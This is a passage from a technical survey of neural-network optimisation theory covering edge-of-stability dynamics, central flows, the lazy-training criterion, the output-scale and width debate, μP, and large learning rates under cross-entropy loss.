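The middle term causes the oscillation that appears in any quadratic loss. The last term comes from the third derivative of the loss and is the gradient of the sharpness. Each gradient descent step therefore also moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces sharpness, and this extra movement grows with the square of the oscillation's size. Its direction doesn't depend on the sign of z, so it accumulates over successive oscillations.

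Write s for the sharpness minus 2/η, P for −∇L · ∇S, which measures how strongly training pushes the sharpness up, and B for ‖∇S‖². The dynamics are approximately

z′ = −(1 + ηs)z

s′ = s + η(P − ½Bz²).

In Berthier's example, P is ε and B is 1. The oscillation grows while s is positive and shrinks while s is negative, and the sharpness falls whenever z² exceeds 2P/B. Damian and colleagues compare this to the equations for predator and prey populations, in which the two populations rise and fall in turn without either growing for ever.

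The catapult is the same mechanism without the upward push. In the solvable network of Lewkowycz and colleagues, with ηλ near 2, the kernel falls by about 2ηf²/m per step. Substituting that network's values (B = 4λ/m, f² = λz² and P = 0) into the equation for s gives exactly this reduction. Since nothing pushes the kernel up again, the loss spikes once and then settles. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues had already suggested that training at the edge of stability could be an endless series of small catapults.

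Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to a constrained version of itself, which follows each ordinary step by moving to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the gradient along q is zero. Their theorem assumes that P is positive, that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold and that the higher derivatives are well behaved. It covers on the order of 1/(η√P) steps. In their experiments on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer, the predictions closely tracked the loss and the sharpness. But the theorem does not prove that training converges or that the loss reaches zero. In most long runs, several eigenvalues also reach the threshold one after another, and the oscillations then interact, often chaotically.

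### Averaging the oscillations away

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, gave up on predicting individual swings and asked where the weights go on average. The swings along q average to zero, but their squares do not. With σ² for the average of z², the averaged weights follow

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

This leaves σ² to find. At the edge the sharpness stays at 2/η, so its rate of change must be zero, and only one value of σ² makes it zero:

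σ² = 2P/B.

The two pushes also balance at this value in the equations of Damian and colleagues. Cohen, Damian and colleagues call the resulting path a central flow. It follows the gradient of the loss after removing the part that would change the sharpness. The loss never rises along the central flow, so the flow separates steady progress from the spikes that the oscillations add.

In Berthier's example, nothing is left after that removal because the only way down the valley leads to higher sharpness, so training stops at w₂ = 6.67. A real network has a huge number of weights but usually only a few directions at the threshold, so it can keep making progress in the other directions.

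When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a matrix of average products of the oscillations replaces σ². Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested this full version of the central flow on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, trained on part of CIFAR-10. The network's sharpness reached the threshold after about 2,900 steps, and a second eigenvalue followed about 700 steps later. The central flow stayed close to the real network's weights throughout, while gradient flow drifted away. The researchers found similar agreement in other architectures and derived central flows for RMSProp, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size.

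The 2024 derivation is informal, but work by Berthier in 2026 partly justifies it. Berthier considers losses made of a steep valley plus a small slope of size ε, like the example above, and argues that gradient descent approaches the central flow as ε goes to zero. In this limit, the weights flip from side to side at every step, the sharpness cycles around the threshold over about 1/√ε steps, and the weights drift along the valley over about 1/ε steps. Berthier's method matches terms by their order in ε without bounding the remainder, so the result is a well-supported conjecture. It also assumes that the limiting path never leaves the stable part of the valley, and Berthier constructs artificial losses for which this assumption fails and the central flow gives a wrong prediction.

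A different line of work starts from the near-repetition of every second step. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) and Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, study a function of two weight settings,

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

Setting its derivative in w to zero gives the gradient descent step from w to w′, w′ = w − η∇L(w). Setting its derivative in w′ to zero gives the step from w′ back to w. A pair where both derivatives are zero is therefore either a fixed point of gradient descent, with w = w′, or a cycle of two points. For two-layer linear networks, this construction does not depend on the width.

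Regis and Chewi derive two models of training from this function, rod flow and the central flow. Rod flow, introduced in *Rod Flow* (2026), follows the midpoint of two successive weight settings and the distance between them. It averages only over the flips from side to side, so it still shows the sharpness cycling when training first reaches the edge. Averaging rod flow over those cycles as well gives the central flow. *Edge Flow* (2026) introduced a third model, in which the centre of the oscillation follows the average of the gradients at its two ends. Regis and Chewi also derive rod and central flows for gradient descent with momentum and for Adam, the most common optimiser in practice, and in their experiments both kinds of flow tracked training through the transition to the edge.

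These models mostly describe full-batch training. With random batches, larger steps still lead to lower sharpness, but the sharpness does not settle at a value that can be computed from the learning rate. *The Road Taken* (2026) compared several optimisers and found that, even in full-batch training, there were systematic deviations from the standard threshold formula that grew with the learning rate.

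A network can also reach the threshold without learning any features. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a model with fixed random features, whose curvature cannot change, trained with normalised SGD, which rescales every gradient to the same length. As the gradients shrink during training, the effective learning rate rises. With large batches it settles at 2 divided by the sharpness, while noise from small batches keeps it lower. If the model is overparameterised and the batches are large, making it wider hardly changes the final effective learning rate. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, training reaches the threshold because the sharpness rises. Here only the effective learning rate changes, so training at the edge is not in itself evidence that features have moved.

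### What large steps do to the kernel's spectrum

To see what the network has learned, one has to look beyond the largest eigenvalue to the other eigenvalues and the eigenvectors. Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* for two-layer networks whose width, number of examples and number of input coordinates are of similar size. They used 1,500 neurons, 2,000 examples and 1,000 coordinates. The inputs were random, and the labels depended mainly on how far each input extends along one hidden direction, with some noise added. All the networks started from the same weights, and Wang and colleagues compared them with a linearised model fitted to the same data. R² is the share of the variation in new labels that the network predicts.

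| Training method | Learning rate | R² | Test error | Kernel spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | 0.636 | 0.364 | Unchanged |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.606 | 0.369 | Unchanged |
| SGD | 22 | 0.761 | 0.238 | One outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.788 | 0.211 | Heavy tail |
| Linearised model | – | 0.681 | 0.319 | Fixed |

At the small rates, the kernel's eigenvalue distribution looked the same before and after training, and the networks did slightly worse than the linearised model. Raising the rate of SGD from 0.1 to 22 produced one eigenvalue well outside the rest and cut the test error by about a third. The leading eigenvector of the kernel lined up with the labels, and the leading singular vector of the hidden weights lined up with the hidden direction, so the network had learned the feature that determined the labels.

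In a series of SGD runs at learning rates from about 4 to 12, the outlier appeared only above a threshold rate, and the alignment strengthened as the rate increased further. Every network was trained until its loss was below 10⁻⁵ and fitted its training data, so the learning rate determined which solution training found. Wang and colleagues did not show that this threshold coincides with the limit for stable training, and a network may start to learn features at a rate that is still stable.

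For full-batch gradient descent on the hidden weights, with a smooth activation function, they also proved that the training loss converges to zero if the ratio of width to input dimension is large enough. The kernel's total change, measured by the Frobenius norm, stays below a constant as the network and the dataset grow together. A bounded change cannot alter the overall distribution of thousands of eigenvalues, but it can change a few of them by a large amount. The theorem therefore allows an outlier eigenvalue, and convergence under it does not imply that the network stayed in the lazy regime.

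On real images the pattern was similar, though less clean. For a small convolutional network separating two classes of CIFAR-10 images, full-batch gradient descent left the kernel's spectrum unchanged and reached 79% test accuracy. SGD gave the spectrum a heavier tail and reached 84%, and Adam gave it a still heavier tail and reached 86.4%. These runs differed in optimiser as well as learning rate, so the improvement cannot be attributed to learning rate alone. A changed spectrum also does not guarantee good predictions. In one synthetic example, the weights developed a heavy tail during training, but R² was −0.48, worse than predicting the average label every time.

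## Is it the width or the scale of the output that keeps features fixed?

The convergence proofs keep a network's features nearly fixed, a regime called lazy training, by making the network very wide. Chizat and colleagues attributed fixed features instead to the output scale α, the number that multiplies the network's output. If α is large enough, a network of any width trains lazily, and so does almost any other differentiable model. If α is small enough, even a very wide network learns features. Later work found that whether a network trains lazily or learns features depends on the product α√m, where m is the width.

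### Comparing two changes over one step

Let h(w) be the vector of the model's predictions on the training examples, y the labels and w₀ the starting weights. The loss is F = ½‖h(w) − y‖². Dh is the matrix of gradients called J earlier, and D²h is the array of second derivatives, which measures how fast Dh changes as the weights move. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way while Dh hardly changes.

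Chizat and colleagues compare the two over one small step of gradient descent, which moves the weights by η‖∇F‖.

- The loss falls by about η‖∇F‖², which is a fraction η‖∇F‖²/F of its value.
- Dh changes by at most η‖∇F‖ · ‖D²h‖, which is a fraction η‖∇F‖ · ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖ of its size.

Dividing the second fraction by the first cancels η and leaves F‖D²h‖/(‖∇F‖ · ‖Dh‖). For the square loss, the gradient is Dhᵀ(h − y), and its length is roughly ‖Dh‖ · ‖h − y‖. Substituting this and dropping a factor of ½ gives the criterion for lazy training:

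κ = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1.

The first factor is the error that training has to remove. The rest measures the model's curvature relative to the square of its slope, ‖Dh‖², which is the tangent kernel's λ_max.

The estimate of the gradient's length is exact only if the whole error lies along the steepest direction. If the error lies along the flattest direction, the gradient is shorter, and the features change √(λ_max/λ_min) times as much for the same progress. The criterion is also sufficient but not necessary, so a model with a large κ may still train lazily. The derivation assumes a small step, so κ cannot predict what happens above the stability threshold.

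### Lazy training with a single weight

Multiplying the output by α multiplies both Dh and D²h by α. Since κ divides by the square of Dh, the rescaled model has

κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖².

If the initial output is zero, the initial error is ‖y‖ at every α, and κ falls as 1/α. This is because αh reaches y exactly when h reaches y/α. For large α, y/α is very close to where h started, and any smooth model is nearly linear over a short enough distance.

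The effect appears even in a model with one weight, αh(w) with h(w) = w + w²/2, trained from w = 0 to fit the label 1. The output starts at 0, and the first and second derivatives of h are both 1 at w = 0, so κ is 1/α. At α = 1, the model fits the label at w = 0.73, where the tangent kernel has tripled. At α = 100, it fits the label at w = 0.00995, where the kernel has grown by only 2%. In general, the kernel grows by a fraction 2/α by the time the model fits the label.

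The initial output has to be near zero for this to work, because otherwise κ levels off at ‖h(w₀)‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖/‖Dh(w₀)‖² however large α becomes. Chizat and colleagues either subtract the initial output from the model or start the neurons in identical pairs with opposite output weights, so that their outputs cancel. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that leaving the initial output in place made no difference when α was about 1 or smaller, but training did not converge when α was much larger.

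Output scale and learning rate also have to change together. The tangent kernel grows as α², so the largest stable learning rate falls as 1/α². In the one-weight example, it falls from 2 to 0.0002 when α rises from 1 to 100. Chizat and colleagues compensate by dividing the loss by α². Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, divided the last layer by a constant γ, which is 1/α, and searched for the best learning rate. For small γ, where training is lazy, it grew as γ², which is the same relation. For large γ it grew only as γ^(2/L), where L is the depth.

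Chizat and colleagues also bound the gap between the predictions of the rescaled model and those of its linearised version. If gradient flow runs for as long as K steps of about the largest safe size, the gap is at most K²κ times the initial error, where κ is computed from the largest values of the derivatives near w₀. With κ = 0.0001, the gap is at most 1% of the initial error after 10 steps, but after 100 steps the bound is as large as the initial error and no longer useful. The bound therefore does not rule out that a model that is lazy early in training stops being lazy if training continues.

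### The factor in front of a two-layer network

In a network with one hidden layer, the output scale is the factor c(m) that multiplies the sum over neurons, which may depend on the width m. If each neuron's contribution is a smooth function of its weights and has mean zero at random initialisation, three estimates determine κ for a fixed set of examples.

- The initial output is a sum of m random terms that partly cancel, so its size is about √m c(m).
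- ‖Dh‖² is a sum of m squares, which do not cancel, so it is about m c(m)².
- A neuron's weights affect only that neuron's term, so the second derivatives form m separate blocks. The norm of the whole array is that of its largest block, about c(m).

Putting these into the criterion, with labels of fixed size, gives

κ ≤ about (√m c(m) + 1) × c(m)/(m c(m)²) = 1/√m + 1/(m c(m)).

The bound goes to zero as the network widens if m c(m) grows without limit. The factor 1/√m in the neural tangent parameterisation meets this condition, but the factor 1/m in the mean-field scaling, which makes the output an average over neurons, does not. The table gives sizes as orders of magnitude in m.

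| | Factor 1/√m | Factor 1/m (mean-field) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial output | 1 | 1/√m |
| Tangent kernel | 1 | 1/m |
| Bound on κ | 1/√m | 1 |
| How far each neuron must move to fit the labels | 1/√m | 1 |
| Learning rate that keeps training time independent of width | Constant | Proportional to m |

With 10,000 neurons, the bound on κ is 0.02 for the first factor and 1.01 for the second. With the first factor, the kernel changes by only about 1/m, which is less than we would expect from κ.

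The evidence that the mean-field network learns features is its infinite-width limit, since an upper bound of 1 does not prove it. As m grows, the neurons behave like a cloud of particles whose distribution follows a differential equation, and they keep moving by an amount that does not shrink with the width. Chizat and Bach had earlier proved that this infinite-width dynamic reaches the lowest possible loss if the initial weights are varied enough.

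### A convergence guarantee at any width

A small κ keeps the model close to its linearised version but does not ensure that the loss reaches zero. For that, Chizat and colleagues assume that σ_min, the smallest singular value of Dh(w₀), is positive, which requires at least as many weights as examples. Its square is the unscaled model's λ_min. Let q bound how much Dh changes per unit of distance in the weights. For the square loss, their theorem requires the initial output ‖h(w₀)‖ to be at most

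C = σ_min³ / (32 ‖Dh(w₀)‖ q),

and the output scale α to be greater than ‖y‖/C. Gradient flow on the loss divided by α² then satisfies

‖αh(w(t)) − y‖ ≤ exp(−λ_min t/4) ‖αh(w₀) − y‖.

The proof has the same structure as the one for wide networks, but here the output scale α keeps the weights near their initial values, because the distance they move falls as 1/α.

The theorem does not mention width, but one can work out what it requires of a two-layer network with the factor 1/√m, a smooth activation function and an initial output of zero. For such a network, q is at most of order √(n/m), and ‖Dh‖ and ‖y‖ are at most of order √n. The condition on α becomes

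α√m ≥ a constant × (n/λ_min)^(3/2).

At α = 1 this is a width of order (n/λ_min)³, which matches Huang and Yau's requirement, but a larger α reduces the required width. For example, with 1,000 examples and λ_min = 0.25, and ignoring the constant, the network needs 64 billion neurons at α = 1. At α = 8,000 it needs 1,000, provided that the narrower network's kernel is still as well conditioned. This calculation is not in the paper, but it supports the paper's claim that fast training can often be guaranteed if one accepts ending up with a linear method.

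With too few parameters, lazy training can converge to a poor local minimum. Chizat and colleagues prove that if the rank of Dh is constant near the starting weights, the initial output is zero and α is large enough, gradient flow converges at a geometric rate to a local minimum. This is generally not the best minimum, because the predictions that a lazy model can reach form a small patch of surface around its starting point, and the labels need not lie on that patch. Weights further away might give a much lower loss, but lazy training never reaches them. The same holds for any finite network trained to minimise the loss over all possible inputs, because the number of examples is then infinite.

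### Students and teachers

To see how much lazy training hurts performance, Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU "student" networks on labels generated by a smaller "teacher" network of the same form, which had three hidden neurons and random weights. The inputs were random points on a unit sphere. They set the output scale through τ, the standard deviation of the student's initial weights. Multiplying every weight in a two-layer ReLU network by τ multiplies the output by τ², so τ² acts as α.

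With inputs in two dimensions, 15 examples and 20 student neurons, the movement of each neuron is easy to plot. The neurons turned towards the teacher's three directions when τ was small, but hardly moved when it was large. Both students reached nearly zero training loss, so that measure alone does not distinguish them.

Chizat and colleagues then trained 50 student neurons on 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. The test loss rose with τ and levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. Because stopping early often improves kernel methods, they also recorded the lowest test loss during training, to rule out overfitting in the final steps as the cause.

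Another experiment varied the width and kept the two factors from the table. As the student widened, the test loss became poor with 1/√m but stayed close to zero with 1/m. The last experiment trained a student of 50 neurons by SGD on fresh inputs at every step, which makes it underparameterised. Students with large τ settled at a high loss, as the theorem on local minima predicts, and those with small τ did well. At intermediate τ, the loss was still falling slowly when the runs ended.

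These results show that the output scale alone can determine whether a network finds the teacher's features. They are weaker evidence that lazy training is worse in general, because a teacher with three neurons is an ideal target for a student that can move its own neurons. However, Chizat and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

### The boundary at α√m

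If the factor in front of the sum is α/√m, the bound on κ becomes 1/√m + 1/(α√m). In a wide network the first term is small, so training is lazy whenever α√m is much larger than 1. In the mean-field scaling, α = 1/√m, so α√m = 1 and the bound no longer implies lazy training.

Geiger and colleagues tested this in deeper networks. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers to separate two groups of Fashion-MNIST images, which are small pictures of clothes. They subtracted the initial output, varied α over 11 orders of magnitude, and repeated the runs at several widths with 10 to 20 random initialisations. The curves of test error against α shifted with width, but they coincided when plotted against α√m and rescaled to a common height. The curves for the relative change in the tangent kernel also coincided when plotted against α√m. The boundary was where the kernel changed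 by about as much as its initial size.

Geiger and colleagues give a heuristic argument, not a proof, that compares how long the features take to change with how long the network takes to fit the data. With the loss divided by α², the input to each hidden neuron changes at a rate of about 1/(α√m), so it takes a time of about α√m to change substantially. Lazy training fits the data in a time that depends on neither α nor m. If α√m is large, training therefore ends before the features have changed much, whereas if it is small, the features change before the network has fitted the data.

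Deep in the feature-learning regime, all the layers must grow to produce outputs of the right size, and the kernel grows with them. For L hidden layers, the predicted relative change in the kernel is (α√m)^(−a), with a = 2/(1 + 1/L). For three layers a is 1.5, although the paper gives 1.66, the value for five. The measured exponent was about 1.3. ReLU networks also had an intermediate regime in which the change scaled as α^(−1/2), so the single boundary between regimes is clearest for smooth activation functions.

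The product α√m also explains why widening a network can move it from feature learning into lazy training. At a fixed α, the product grows with width, so the network eventually crosses between the two. In earlier experiments by Geiger and co-workers, the average of several networks predicted best at a finite width and got worse beyond it, which they attribute to this crossing.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found the same product in a model they could solve. The model is a matrix UVᵀ, and its width is m, the number of columns in U and in V. If the entries of U and V start as independent random numbers of size s, each entry of UVᵀ is a sum of m terms with random signs, so its size is about s²√m. Training also depends on UUᵀ and VVᵀ, whose diagonal entries are sums of m squares, of size s²m. The scale that governs training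 is therefore √m times larger than the scale of the output.

For the special case of commuting measurement matrices, they proved what this implies as the width goes to infinity and the output scale to zero. If the product of output scale and √m grows without limit, gradient flow finds the solution of a fixed kernel. If the product goes to zero, it finds the solution with the smallest sum of singular values, which favours matrices of low rank. For values in between, the solution changes smoothly from one to the other. Experiments on filling in the missing entries of a matrix, which the theorem does not cover, showed the same pattern.

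More recent work uses the product α√m to resolve conflicting results on whether widening a network reduces forgetting of earlier tasks. Wenger and colleagues found that it did not in a residual network, although others had found that it did. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 classes presented as a sequence of tasks, under two scalings. In the neural tangent parameterisation, forgetting fell as the network widened. The second scaling divides the output by γ₀√m and multiplies the learning rate by γ₀²m, which holds α√m constant as the width grows. With γ₀ = 1, widening did not reduce forgetting. Lowering γ₀ makes training lazier, and forgetting rose sharply once γ₀ exceeded about 0.1. The best γ₀ carried over from one width to another. They also repeated Wenger and colleagues' experiment and found that long training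 at fairly large learning rates changed the kernel more. They conclude that those networks had left the lazy regime.

### The case for width

In *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue that output scale does not explain why features stay fixed in the networks that Jacot and colleagues studied. They separate κ into the initial error, ‖h(w₀) − y‖, and the curvature ratio, ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖². Raising α shrinks the error relative to the output scale but does not change the curvature ratio. This amounts to dividing the labels by α, which nobody does in practice. As a network with the usual initialisation gets wider, the curvature ratio shrinks while the error stays an ordinary size.

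The ratio shrinks because the two norms combine the neurons' contributions differently. In a two-layer network with the factor 1/√m, the second derivative of the output with respect to each hidden weight is of order 1/√m, and the norm of the matrix of second derivatives is only as large as its largest entry. The squared slope is a sum of m squares, each of order 1/m, so it stays of order 1. Liu and colleagues prove the same 1/√m decline, up to logarithmic factors, for deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activation functions. The decline holds at any fixed distance from the starting weights, so the weight vector can move a distance of order 1 while the model stays close to linear. Raising α instead shortens the distance the weights travel and leaves the model's curvature unchanged.

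If the output layer is non-linear, width alone does not keep the kernel fixed, but a large output scale still can. Suppose a wide network's output f starts at 0 and the final prediction is exp(f), which starts at 1. The gradient of exp(f) is exp(f) times the gradient of f. To fit a label of 2, exp(f) must double, so the kernel entry for that example must quadruple, however wide the network is. If the model is instead α(exp(f) − 1), with α = 100 and a label of 1, the entry grows by only 2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the kernels of networks with non-linear outputs change during training even at infinite width. They also construct examples that gradient descent can still provably optimise, so convergence does not require a fixed kernel.

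Chizat and colleagues accept the proof by Jacot and colleagues that networks with the usual random initialisation become lazy as all their layers widen, but they dispute that the wide networks which perform well in practice are near that limit. Their own two-layer bound covers width as well as scale, since κ shrinks with width when the output carries the factor 1/√m. Woodworth and colleagues also conclude that width matters. Enlarging the initial weights of a network of fixed width makes its internal activations explode, even if the final output starts at zero, whereas extra width produces lazy training while the activations stay at an ordinary size.

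The critique therefore holds in a narrower form. Width leads to lazy training only in combination with a rule for how the output scale changes as the network grows, and the usual rule is not the only one possible. Chizat and colleagues thought that networks of more than two layers had little alternative, because other independent random initialisations make the first gradients explode or vanish. But scaling down only the last layer leaves the signals in the hidden layers intact. In their survey of the field, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) credit Geiger and co-workers and, separately, Yang and Hu with showing that this works at any depth. They report that theorists now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

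Simon and colleagues also treat the output scale as a control that works at finite width. They repeated the two-dimensional teacher-student experiment with 200 student neurons and a factor of α′/m in front of the sum, so that α′ equals α√m. At α′ = 0.1, the neurons grew and gathered around the teacher's directions. At α′ = 30, they barely moved while the loss fell. These results agree with the boundary that Geiger and colleagues predict at α′ = 1.

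A single number does not describe every network, however. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites several studies in which the overall and relative scales of the layers produced a continuous range of behaviour between lazy training and feature learning. Ordinary practice may lie inside that range. In experiments by Woodworth and colleagues with deep ReLU networks, the standard initialisations were right at the edge of the lazy regime. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is close to linear. The criterion κ may explain this, since a model that has already learned most of what it needs starts with a small error.

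## How must the learning rate change with width if features are to be learned?

Each layer of a deep network has its own initial scale and can have its own learning rate, so a rule for widening the network has to cover all of them. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked out which rules let features keep changing during training as the width m goes to infinity. The standard parameterisation with one global learning rate does not allow this if the outputs have to stay finite. Yet ordinary networks learn features while training at larger rates than this theory permits, and much of the reason is the loss function.

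### Powers of the width

Take a fully connected network with L hidden layers of m neurons. It has an input matrix, L − 1 hidden matrices that turn m activations into m new ones, and an output matrix. Yang and Hu let each scale be a power of m:

- layer l multiplies its trained weights by m^(−a_l),
- those weights start as Gaussian numbers with standard deviation m^(−b_l),
- SGD uses a learning rate of η₀m^(−c), where η₀ does not depend on the width.

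These exponents are partly redundant, because adding θ to every a_l, subtracting it from every b_l and subtracting 2θ from c leaves the network's predictions unchanged throughout training. Shifting a_l and b_l this way for only one layer, with c fixed, is equivalent to giving that layer its own learning rate. The standard, neural tangent and mean-field scalings are all particular choices of these exponents.

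Yang and Hu call a choice of exponents unstable if activations or outputs grow without limit as m grows, and trivial if the output never changes in the limit. They prove that every other choice falls into one of two classes. Over a fixed number of SGD steps, the activations in the last hidden layer change by order m^(−r), where r is calculated from the exponents. If r = 0, the features still change at infinite width. If r > 0, they do not, and the predictions follow gradient descent with a fixed kernel. The neural tangent parameterisation has r = ½.

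The proof assumes that the activation function is tanh or a smooth approximation of the ReLU. Some non-linearity is necessary, because a linear network with one hidden layer that trains only its first layer belongs to both classes. The theorem also assumes that the number of steps stays fixed as the width m grows, so it does not cover a catapult, which takes about log m steps.

The classification also implies that, in the infinite-width limit, any choice that learns features gives a network whose output is zero at the start of training. It rules out an intermediate theory in which each update to the predictions depends only on the current predictions but is non-linear in the loss derivative. Quadratic models of the kind used to study catapults therefore cannot be the infinite-width limit of any network in this family.

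### Why a rate of 1/m freezes the features

Yang and Hu explain the standard parameterisation with a linear network that has two hidden layers. Its output is f = v · (Wh), where h = Ux holds the activations of the first hidden layer. The entries of h are of order 1, and those of W and v are of order 1/√m. Suppose that only W trains, on a single example, and let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The gradient of f with respect to W is the matrix vhᵀ, so one step at learning rate η changes W by −ηe vhᵀ. On the next pass through the network,

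change in Wh = −ηe (h · h) v

change in f = −ηe (h · h)(v · v).

The sum h · h has m terms of order 1, so it is of order m. The sum v · v has m terms of order 1/m, so it is of order 1. Each activation in the second hidden layer therefore changes by about η√m, and the output changes by about ηm.

The output moves √m times as far as any single activation because the m small shifts in the activations reinforce one another, as they do in the neural tangent parameterisation. For a width of 10,000, this factor is on the order of 100.

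| Learning rate | Change in each activation | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1/m = 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1/√m = 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

A learning rate of order 1/m is the largest that keeps the output finite as the width m grows, and at that rate the activations change by only order 1/√m. Yang and Hu prove the same for non-linear networks of any depth. When they trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with a squared loss, the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/m, as predicted.

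### The maximal update parameterisation

The output is too sensitive because the output weights are too large. If they start at order 1/m instead of 1/√m, then v · v is of order 1/m, and one step changes both the activations and the output by about η. A learning rate for W that does not depend on m therefore changes the features while keeping the output bounded. The initial output is of order 1/√m, so it tends to zero as m grows, as it must in any network that learns features.

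The input weights U and output weights v need different learning rates. An input x has a fixed number of coordinates, so no sum over m neurons amplifies a change in U. The gradient at each first-layer neuron is of order 1/m, so the rate for U must be of order m to compensate. For v, the gradient is the vector of activations, so one step changes the output by order ηm and the rate must be of order 1/m. These choices make up the maximal update parameterisation, μP. The table compares it with the other scalings after moving all factors of m into the initial weights and the rates.

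| | Input matrix | Hidden matrices | Output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, standard and neural tangent | 1 | 1/√m | 1/√m |
| Initial weights, μP | 1 | 1/√m | 1/m |
| Rate, standard, with finite outputs | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m |
| Rate, neural tangent | 1 | 1/m | 1/m |
| Rate, μP | m | 1 | 1/m |

For one hidden layer, μP is the mean-field scaling. Yang and Hu prove that μP is the only stable scaling in which every matrix changes the signal by an amount of order 1 and the output weights start as large as possible.

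An individual hidden weight still hardly moves under μP. It starts at about 1/√m and changes by about 1/m, so its relative change shrinks as the network widens. The features change anyway because the entries of the update act together. A random m × m matrix with entries of size 1/√m multiplies a vector's length by at most about 2, and a rank-one matrix with entries of size 1/m multiplies the length of a suitably aligned vector by a comparable factor of about 1. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) turns this observation into a condition on how much each layer's weights and updates can lengthen a vector, and proves that μP is the only stable choice in the family that meets the condition at almost every learning rate.

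Yang and Hu also considered the standard parameterisation with a learning rate of 1/√m. After one step, the hidden activations change by order 1, as in μP, but the output grows to order √m, so they excluded this combination as unstable.

### How cross-entropy loss tolerates growing outputs

In practice, the best learning rate in the standard parameterisation often falls more slowly than 1/m, commonly at about 1/√m, and the networks learn features. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) tested several explanations for this slower decline in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*.

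The gap was larger in networks with a single hidden layer and appeared within one pass through the data, which counts against the idea that departures from the infinite-width theory build up over many layers or many steps.

Another concerns the sums over m neurons. The derivation above assumes that each weight update lines up with the activations it acts on, so that the sum grows as m. If the two were unrelated, the sum would grow only as √m, and the largest safe rate would be √m times higher, which matches the size of the gap. Everett and co-workers proposed this in 2024. Haas and colleagues measured the alignment in transformers trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also steadily shrinks the weights, by dividing each update's effect on the incoming activations by the largest effect an update of that strength could have. Alignment often fell during training, but even after about 2,000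 batches it barely depended on width.

In the standard parameterisation, the sharpness of the two-layer linear model grows instead of falling when the learning rate exceeds order 1/m, so the catapult does not explain the gap either.

Haas and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and language modelling. The network produces one output per class, and softmax turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to each output is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 0 or 1, so it lies between −1 and 1 however large the outputs become. With a squared loss, the derivative is f − y, so it grows with the output.

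This difference determines what happens after the first step. With a learning rate of η₀m^(−c), the first step produces outputs of order m^(1−c), which grow with width if c < 1. Under the squared loss, the next gradient is larger by the same factor, the next step is larger still, and training diverges. Under cross-entropy, the loss derivative stays bounded, and the hidden activations change by about m^(½−c), so they do not blow up as long as c is at least ½. Haas and colleagues prove the following for SGD on networks with at least two hidden layers.

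| Learning rate η₀m^(−c) | Outputs | Change in hidden-layer activations | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c ≥ 1 | Bounded | At most 1/√m | Stable, features freeze | Stable, features freeze |
| ½ ≤ c < 1 | Grow as m^(1−c) | m^(½−c) | Activations and gradients stay bounded | Diverges |
| c < ½ | Diverge | Diverges | Diverges | Diverges |

They call the middle range controlled divergence. At its lower edge, c = ½, the hidden layers keep learning features at any width, but the input layer does not, because its activations change by only about 1/m. Yang and Hu excluded this case, which the bounded derivative makes usable.

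A network with one hidden layer has no hidden matrices, and its input layer can use a constant learning rate, so its range of controlled divergence extends down to c = 0. The paper's main text gives the upper end of that range as 1, but a remark in its appendix gives ½. Counting powers of m supports 1, since the outputs grow as m^(1−c) here too.

A squared loss on the softmax probabilities does not have the same benefit, because its gradient contains the derivative of the softmax as an extra factor. This factor vanishes when the outputs are very large, so training can stall.

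These results describe the size of each quantity after a fixed number of steps, for a smooth approximation of the ReLU. They do not show that the training loss reaches zero. The analysis also implies that, at c = ½, a single training step on an example makes a very wide network assign that example's label a probability close to 1. Haas and colleagues suggest that this may contribute to the overconfidence of large networks.

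### Measured limits in wide networks

Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks up to a width of 16,384 on image data, and GPT-style language models up to a width of 4,096 (1.4 billion parameters). Each run made a single pass through the data.

With SGD and cross-entropy, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly as 1/√m in both kinds of network, where m is the width. With a squared loss in the fully connected networks, it fell as 1/m. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 therefore divides the largest stable rate by about 4 under cross-entropy and by 16 under the squared loss. In the language models, the best rate followed the largest stable rate. On CIFAR-10, the best rate fell more slowly than the largest stable rate until the two met at a width within the tested range.

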